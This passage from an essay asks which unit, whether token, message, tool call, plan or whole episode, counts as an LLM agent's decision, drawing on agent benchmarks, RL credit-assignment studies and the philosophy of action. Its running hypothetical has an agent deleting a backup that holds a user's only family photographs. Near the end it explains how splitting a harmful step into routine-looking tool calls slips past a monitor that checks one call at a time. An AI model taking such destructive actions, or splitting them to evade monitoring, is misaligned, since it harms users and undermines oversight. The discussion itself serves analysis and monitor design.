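| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% |
| WebArena | 42–68% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three as 22–45%, but their detailed results for SWE-bench Verified go down to 12%.

Agents were less likely to follow the order of longer plans. On ALFWorld, they kept the order in 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, in 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost never in longer ones. Some decline is inevitable when a single missed step fails the whole run. An agent with a 0.85 probability of carrying out each step would complete 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The observed decline is steeper, perhaps because tasks with longer plans are harder.

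The matching program is also unreliable. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.35. Even people often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan, so the percentages are rough.

Departing from a plan need not be a mistake, as the theorem about interrupting options shows. To separate sensible revision from drift, one would have to check whether agents left their plans after learning something unexpected, and the pass rates don't show this. The success rates suggest that strict obedience is not ideal. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, they were as follows:

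| How the agent worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Step by step, without a written plan | 44% |
| Step by step, with a plan in its context | 48% |
| Software enforced a fixed plan | 56% |
| Software had the agent revise the plan after each step | 63% |
| Software split the task into subgoals | 84% |
| Software ran several plans and picked the best result | 92% |

Writing a plan helped little here, and on Mind2Web all three models did slightly worse with a plan. Enforcement helped much more, but the last method also had more attempts at each task. With three attempts, the subgoal method's success rose to 96%.

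A plan in the context can still change what an agent does. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent, using four models and eight variations of a plan that the researchers wrote. Agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Adding relevant phases near the start could also hurt performance, particularly when they didn't fit the model's usual way of working. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from training, which were often incomplete. The plan's influence is not evidence that an agent makes its early calls because of its later ones.

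Oota and colleagues also let the models choose which of the four enforced methods to use for each task, which makes choosing the kind of plan an action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks when it chose the method, compared with 92% when it always ran several plans. Letting the models choose did worse than the best single method in nearly every combination of model and task set.

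For each unit, the claim that a model plans has a different meaning and calls for different evidence:

| Unit | What "it plans" would mean | What would show it | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The model picks a token because of a later one | Changing the internal representation of the later word changes the words before it to suit | Present for "an" and "is" in larger Qwen-3 models and for some rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku; little sign of it across whole lines of verse in Qwen-3 |
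| Message | The model writes one message to prepare for another | Changing what a later message has to achieve changes the earlier one | No direct test; Okcu and colleagues show how a move becomes fixed within one message |
| Tool call | The agent makes one call so that a later one can succeed | Editing a later step of the plan changes the calls that lead up to it | Agents kept the order of their stated plans in 12–68% of runs, depending on model and tasks; no test of edited later steps |
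| Plan | The agent adopts one plan to make another possible | Changing the second plan changes the choice of the first | Models can choose between kinds of plan, but usually do worse than the best fixed choice; no test of one plan preparing for another |
| Episode policy | Nothing, because there is only one action | Nothing could | The claim doesn't apply |

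## What could make one unit the right one

The same run can be validly described in terms of tokens, messages, tool calls, plans or an episode policy, but philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed or assumed several grounds for preferring one of these units. The right unit might be the one at which the agent learns something new, training assigns a reward, a different output would have changed the result, goals best predict behaviour, or it makes sense to hold someone responsible.

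### New information

An agent gains from delaying a choice only if it observes something in the meantime, like the result of the check on the newer backup. Everything an agent outputs between two observations can therefore count as one decision. In the disk example, this gives three decisions, one per message. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole message as one action because the environment does nothing between its tokens.

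This settles where a decision ends, but not whether the reasoning before a call is part of it. Two projects that train agents on the puzzles Sokoban and FrozenLake disagree on this point. In both, the model writes its reasoning and then a command in marked fields. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the action as the reasoning together with the command, while *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the command alone. The unit is therefore the message under the first definition and the tool call under the second, although the environment responds at the same moments under both.

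Ren and colleagues also measured how an agent's expected reward changes during a run. Their training method uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate at every token how much reward the agent will eventually get. They analysed 2,048 episodes of a search agent, with about eight messages each. In the median episode, differences between messages accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the critic's estimates.

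This percentage can't show that prospects change mainly when results arrive. If an estimate rose by the same small amount at every token across eight equally long messages, 1 − 1/8², or 98%, of the variance would also lie between messages. The researchers' plots give more direct evidence, since they do show estimates jumping when results arrive, but they cover only two episodes.

A language model's preferred action can change without any new observation, which is a serious difficulty for this criterion. An ideal agent knows everything that follows from its observations, but a language model has to work it out. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move typically changed several times before it settled. If these changes are part of deciding, much of the deciding happens between observations.

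The boundaries also depend on the harness. Suppose the user can interrupt the agent in the middle of a message. Each new token then comes with the information that she hasn't interrupted, so the same network makes many more decisions than before.

### What the reward scores

Training turns a network into an agent, so one could also count whatever receives one reward in training as one action. The unit would be the whole episode if developers score a run by how much disk space it frees, or the message if they score each message. But most agents would then have at least two units, because they have gone through both pretraining, which gives every token its own loss, and reinforcement learning, which usually scores something longer.

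In a more promising version, the right unit is the one that makes training work best. When a run gets a single score at the end, the training algorithm works out which outputs deserve credit by estimating advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better the agent does after taking it than it does on average from the same point. PPO, a standard algorithm, uses a critic to estimate an advantage for every token. GRPO runs the same task several times instead of using a critic, and gives every token in a run the same advantage, based on how far the run's score is above or below the group's average.

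*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the message as the unit and treats each message in an episode as the action of a separate virtual agent. All the virtual agents share the final reward. The algorithm updates the messages in reverse order.

Suppose an agent writes two messages, each either A or B. The reward is 1 for AA, 2 for BB and 0 otherwise. The agent almost always starts with A, and its second message is almost always A whatever the first was. If the algorithm began by updating how the agent chooses its first message, it would favour A, because a B would usually be followed by A and earn nothing. Updating the second choice first teaches the agent to follow A with A and B with B. Starting with B then earns 2 and starting with A earns 1, so the algorithm moves the agent towards starting with B.

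Hu and colleagues prove that with this order, any policy the training settles on is optimal for the whole episode. The proof assumes accurate advantages, bounded rewards and a separate policy for each message. It doesn't cover random tool results, because it defines the value of an unfinished episode as the best reward the remaining messages can achieve, without averaging over what tools might return. A real agent, however, uses one network for all its messages, so an update for the first message can undo what the network learned about the third. Hu and colleagues respond that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently in each turn.

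The analysis also shows that token-level training with PPO converges to the best policy in tasks with many messages if its critic is perfect. GSPO, an earlier algorithm that treats whole messages as actions, has no such guarantee in those tasks. Treating messages as actions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to guarantee convergence.

The researchers compared the algorithms on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two benchmarks that require several steps of tool use. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over both:

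| Algorithm | Unit | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | Token | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | Message | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| SeeUPO | Message | 53.1 | 60.8 |

SeeUPO did best by a wide margin, but GSPO did worst with both models, so the gain can't come from the unit alone. The order of updates also mattered, since the average with Qwen3-14B fell from 60.8% to 55.2% when the algorithm started with the first message, and to 42.3% with a random order. Without rescaling the advantages, the average was 47.1%. With a kind of rescaling that breaks the convergence guarantee, it was 60.3%, almost the same as for the recommended version, so the proof explains only part of SeeUPO's success.

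Ren and colleagues combine messages and tokens. Their method first estimates an advantage for each message, using the critic's values at the start of each message. It then adjusts this number for each token:

advantage of token i = message advantage + β · (local estimate for token i − average local estimate in the message)

Suppose the message advantage is 0.4, the local estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and β is 1. The tokens then receive 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which still average 0.4. With β = 0, every token in the message would receive 0.4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also estimate advantages first for messages and then for tokens, with a separate discount factor for each.

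On three tests that require searching for information, a model with 4 billion parameters solved the following percentages of problems on a single attempt:

| How training assigned credit | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token (PPO) | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| Per message only (β = 0) | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| Both (β = 1) | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |

Credit per message did slightly better than credit per token, and using both did clearly better than either. With a larger model, the combined method also beat every other algorithm in the comparison, though by only 0.1 points on HLE. Each result is from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

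Ren and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer messages. Training algorithms use data from the old policy to estimate how good a new one will be, and the estimate gets worse as the policies move apart. They prove one lower bound on the improvement with messages as the unit and another with tokens. For an episode of eight messages with up to 200 tokens each, a reward between 0 and 1, and a limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence per message, the message-level bound subtracts at most 0.56 from the estimated gain. The token-level bound subtracts up to a further 15.9, because it leaves out how changes to earlier tokens affect which texts the later ones continue. No gain can exceed 1, so the token-level bound cannot guarantee any improvement in this example. However, these are worst-case figures, and token-level training often works well in practice.

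Such results show which unit makes it easier to learn from a noisy score, but they may not show the scale at which the trained model decides. If a message-level algorithm and a token-level algorithm happened to produce exactly the same weights, the two networks would behave identically, so it would be odd to say that one chooses messages and the other chooses tokens. Hu and colleagues say that their picture of many virtual agents applies only to training and doesn't correspond to any mechanism when the model runs. Training on whole episodes might still lead a network to represent its choices at a larger scale, but confirming that would require looking inside the network.

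### Tokens that make a difference

A token is plausibly a decision only if a different token would change what the agent does later. In the disk example, suppose the model has written "The 2021 backup is". It deletes the backup with probability 0.95 if the next word is "redundant" and 0.02 if it is "irreplaceable", so the choice of that word is a decision. The choice between "big" and "large" a few words later probably isn't. By this criterion, only a few tokens are decisions, and the rest carry out choices already made.

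Tokens in commands are obvious candidates, because only they reach the environment. He and colleagues counted them in four environments before any reinforcement learning. Command tokens ranged from 2.6% of the output in FrozenLake to 15.3% in Sudoku. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 2,133 tokens per run, about 156 of them in commands. The share in the disk example is unusually high, at 22% (40 of 180 tokens).

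He and colleagues call this imbalance the action bottleneck, because standard training spreads its updates over all tokens, so most updates go to reasoning. To estimate which tokens matter, they measured the energy at each position, defined as minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. In Sokoban, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the average energy of the command tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the reward varied between runs of the same task. For the reasoning tokens, the correlation was close to zero.

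This correlation is weak evidence about decisions. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the token probabilities, so two models that behave identically can have different energies. The correlation is also about which tasks have uncertain results, and doesn't show what would have happened if the model had picked another token.

Their training method gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to uncertain command tokens. With PPO, it raised success from 26.2% to 37.5% in Sokoban with the larger model, and from 16.2% to 81.4% in Sudoku with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. But when the researchers gave reasoning tokens no weight at all, training in WebShop eventually collapsed. The best weight for reasoning tokens was 0.3 in WebShop and 0.1 in Sokoban. Reasoning therefore affects what the agent does, even though the parser discards it. A command token may only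 carry out a choice the model made hundreds of tokens earlier, as often seems to have happened in the grid experiment.

Another approach is to look for tokens where the model is uncertain. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition mathematics. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain of the next token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The most uncertain tokens, which the researchers call forking tokens, were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose" that start or connect steps of an argument. The most predictable tokens mostly completed words or formulas.

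Wang, Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning (RL) to only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 7.7 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 11.0 points on the 2025 one. It made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80% did much worse. In a 14-billion-parameter model, at least 86% of the most uncertain positions were the same as before RL. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) similarly found that RL substantially changes only a small fraction of next-token distributions.

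Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, not how much depends on that token. A model that is equally likely to write "big" or "large" has an entropy of 0.69, which is high enough for a forking token even if nothing depends on the word. If it instead writes "delete" with probability 0.99 and "keep" with probability 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, even though the outcome depends on which word it writes.

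*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures influence more directly. It masks one token in a finished text and calculates the KL divergence I between the model's predictions of the answer before and after. Masking the token can change the probability of any set of answers by at most √(I/2), which is 0.1 when I = 0.02.

This test can miss decisions because the rest of the text stays in place. If the model writes "redundant" and then explains why nobody needs the 2021 backup, masking "redundant" may have little effect, even though the model would have continued differently if it had written "irreplaceable". If the text contains two reasons that are each sufficient for the deletion, masking either one changes nothing, though removing both would.

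The important tokens also don't form a fixed class of words. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) compares how likely tokens are under the original prompt and under prompts with counterfactual information about the outcome. The likelihood of words such as "But", "So" and "Wait" often shifts strongly, while digits dominate the list of tokens that hardly shift. But "The" is near the top of the list of tokens that shift strongly and also appears more than 70,000 times among those that hardly shift.

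The tokens that carry an influence inside the network may be different again. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studies how a suggestion in the prompt, such as that the author of a story is in the wrong, affects the model's later reasoning. The tokens with the highest attribution scores were mostly spaces, punctuation and words copied from the question. In one example, changing the internal representation at one of these filler tokens moved the model's output towards the alternative answer. A space has no plausible alternative that would express a different choice, so a choice can be altered at a token where the text doesn't express one.

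Even with a perfect test of influence, somebody must decide which results count as different before the test can identify important tokens. If the result is the exact wording of the final report, choosing "big" instead of "large" changes it. If the result is the amount of free space on the disk, choosing between two files of equal size makes no difference.

### Where goals predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for beliefs and desires that doesn't require looking inside a system. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour in which one assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants. It is usually easier to predict a chess computer's next move by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its circuits. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour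 this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters.

The right unit may be the one at which an agent's goals best predict its actions. Someone who knows that the user wants more space can predict that the agent will delete a large, redundant file, but that knowledge is little help in predicting whether the agent will write "redundant" or "unnecessary" first. This criterion therefore seems to favour tool calls or plans.

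Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. If they watched a stockbroker place an order, they could predict his finger movements and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. When an agent deletes a file, an observer who computed every token probability would predict its output as well as anyone can, but could miss that many other texts would have deleted the same file.

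Knowing an agent's goal can improve prediction by the same amount whether the unit is the tool call or the token. Suppose one observer knows only how often the agent uses each command, and gives the deletion of the 2021 backup a probability of 0.1. Another also knows the agent's goal and gives it 0.8, an advantage of log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. If both observers predict the wording of the call in the same way, the second one's advantage over the call's 20 tokens also adds up to 3 bits, by the chain rule. For prediction, the tool-call description is better only because nobody has to predict the wording.

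How much this saving matters depends on the observer. Accuracy alone would favour very coarse descriptions, since "the disk will have more free space" is more likely to be right than any prediction about a particular file. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett accepts that two people can see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that both may be right. So the right unit by this criterion may differ between a user who wants to know whether the task will succeed and an engineer who has to approve each command. It is also still an assumption that goals predict an agent's tool calls well.

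*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues, uses a causal test instead of prediction. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. The test uses a causal diagram with one set of variables for what happens and another for the mechanisms that determine it. An experimenter changes a mechanism and checks whether the system's policy adapts.

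In the disk example, the variables could be the tool call, the files left on the disk and the amount of free space. Suppose the harness starts moving deleted files to a recycle bin, which frees no space. An agent that knows about the change, or is retrained after it, may start emptying the bin. A script that always deletes the oldest file would carry on as before. By this test, the tool call counts as a decision when the agent makes it, but not when the script does.

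Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the diagram contains. With one variable per token, the word that names the command adapts to the change in the harness, while the closing bracket stays the same. If a single variable covers the agent's whole behaviour, the only decision is the episode policy. Someone therefore has to propose a unit before the test can show that it responds to its consequences.

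### Effects and responsibility

People often want to know what an agent did so they can judge whether it did something wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the classic discussion of how an action relates to its descriptions. She imagines a man who pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the people in it. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, filling the water tank and poisoning the inhabitants, and Anscombe holds that these are four descriptions of one action. Pumping may also make his shadow move on the rocks, which he may not know or care about.

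The action is intentional under some of these descriptions and not under others. Anscombe's test is whether a certain kind of "why?" question applies. The man can give a reason for operating the pump, but if someone asks why he is making that shadow, he can reject the question by saying he didn't know he was doing it.

When the agent in the disk example deletes the 2021 backup, it also outputs 20 tokens, calls a tool and frees 30 gigabytes. Suppose the backup held the only copy of some family photographs. If nothing in the agent's input mentioned them, the agent destroyed the photographs but did not do so intentionally. If the list of files showed that no other copy existed, there is a much stronger case for calling their destruction intentional, even though the tokens of the call could be identical.

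One reason to choose the tool call for questions about harm is that it is the smallest unit that changes anything on the user's disk. But single calls can be too small. An agent could move a backup to a temporary folder in one call and empty all temporary folders in another. Each call might look routine, and someone would have to consider them together to see the harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes monitoring whole sequences of actions, because checking each one separately can miss their combined effect.

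One difficulty with drawing a unit from Anscombe is that her test relies on the agent's own answer. A model will readily explain why it deleted a file, but the explanation is more text and may not match what caused the deletion. An investigator could instead test whether the agent would have acted differently if its input had mentioned the photographs, but this would show only that the agent is sensitive to that information, not that it knows what it is doing.

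The other difficulty is that Anscombe's argument is about several descriptions of the same event, and a token and an episode aren't the same event. Her account explains why "outputting 20 tokens" and "deleting the backup" can both be true of one stretch of output, but not where that stretch should begin or end. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), denied that there is only one action. He held that the man poisons the inhabitants by operating the pump, but that these are distinct acts. On his account, the deletion contains many acts, whatever unit one uses.

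### The case for one privileged unit

The strongest case for a single unit combines several of these considerations. A message that ends in a tool call is followed by new information, has effects outside the text and is a natural thing to hold someone responsible for. The command is easier to predict from the model's goals than its wording is. It also stays the same when the model rephrases its reasoning, when developers change how text divides into tokens, or when speculative decoding speeds up generation. If different tests point to roughly the same boundary, the simplest explanation is that the boundary is real. Hard cases, such as a message with two calls, don't have to refute this. Biologists can disagree about whether some coral colonies are one organism or many without concluding that dogs are organisms only by convention.

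However, these tests aren't independent, because they all rely on the harness. The harness determines when results come back, which texts have effects and which differences in wording are irrelevant. If it ran each line of a message as soon as the model finished writing that line, the boundaries drawn by the tests would all move together. A defender of the tests can reply that the agent is the model and the harness together, and that its actions depend on the harness much as a person's wave depends on their arm. This is a good reply for claims about the whole agent, but it is less helpful for claims about the model, because developers can place the same model in many harnesses.

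Someone interested in the model alone might treat the token as the right unit. The model generates tokens one at a time whatever the harness does, and messages and plans are made up entirely of tokens. People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" often add that it only appears to make larger choices.

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this confuses levels. He compares a language model with a human brain, which according to the theory of predictive coding learns largely by predicting what its senses will report next. Evolution shaped the brain's learning methods because they helped people survive and reproduce. A person solving a sum carries out steps of arithmetic, without thinking about reproduction or predicting a sensation. In the same way, training on next-token prediction explains how a model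 acquired its internal processes, but not what they are.

Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. It represents this number as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the helix. So even when the task is to predict a token, the phrase "next-token predictor" doesn't explain how the model does it.

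Alexander was responding to people who accept that fine-tuning changes a model but see it as a layer added to a machine that basically predicts tokens. They can still reply that predicting sensations is only how a brain learns, and a person acts by moving muscles, whereas producing the next token is also how a language model acts every time it runs. The comparison between brains and models therefore leaves out a difference that can matter. Low-temperature sampling can miss the most probable text because the program commits to one token before choosing the next, and nothing about the model's internal processes removes that constraint. Alexander allows that some differences between the algorithms of brains and models may be important.

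This reply justifies studying tokens, but it doesn't show that a model is just a next-token predictor. Describing a chess player as someone who moves pieces one at a time is accurate and explains why they can't take back a move, but it doesn't mean they have no strategy. After reinforcement learning, a model's token probabilities are also no longer trained only to match existing text, so even "predictor" describes the model less accurately.

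### The case for units as tools

The alternative is to choose a unit to suit the question. A security team that wants to know whether an agent can delete files without approval should count tool calls. A researcher who wants to know why a model wrote "an" before "accountant" needs to look at tokens. A company comparing two sets of instructions needs to compare episode policies, because each set affects how the agent would respond to situations that may not arise in every run. These descriptions are compatible, since one can usually derive the coarser ones from the finer ones and the rules of the harness. Once someone has listed the tokens, the calls and their effects, there may be no further fact about which was the real action.

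On this view, some units are still better than others for a given question. A monitor that checks one call at a time will miss the trick of copying a file and then deleting the copy, so its unit is wrong for the question, whatever its designers prefer. Answers that depend on the unit can also be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are facts. Similarly, whether an agent is myopic can be a fact relative to a step, even if the question has no answer until a step is specified.

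Critics can object that fitting the unit to the question leaves too much room for convenient choices. After an accident, a developer could describe the agent as merely predicting words, while someone who wanted the agent to sound sinister could describe the same run as one long plan. The best protection is to choose the unit before looking at the evidence and to explain why the question requires it. But people may disagree about which question matters. A user whose photographs are gone wants to know whether the agent destroyed them, and she may not accept that the answer depends on what an engineer was trying to find out.

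Evidence from inside networks could strengthen the case for one right unit if it showed that models complete their choices at the same kind of boundary in many tasks. In the planning experiments so far, the boundary seems to be a paragraph break in one case, the middle of the reasoning in another and the last word of a line of verse in a third. These studies cover a few small or medium-sized models and use different methods, so a common boundary could still emerge, but for now the results fit better with the view that the right unit depends on the question.
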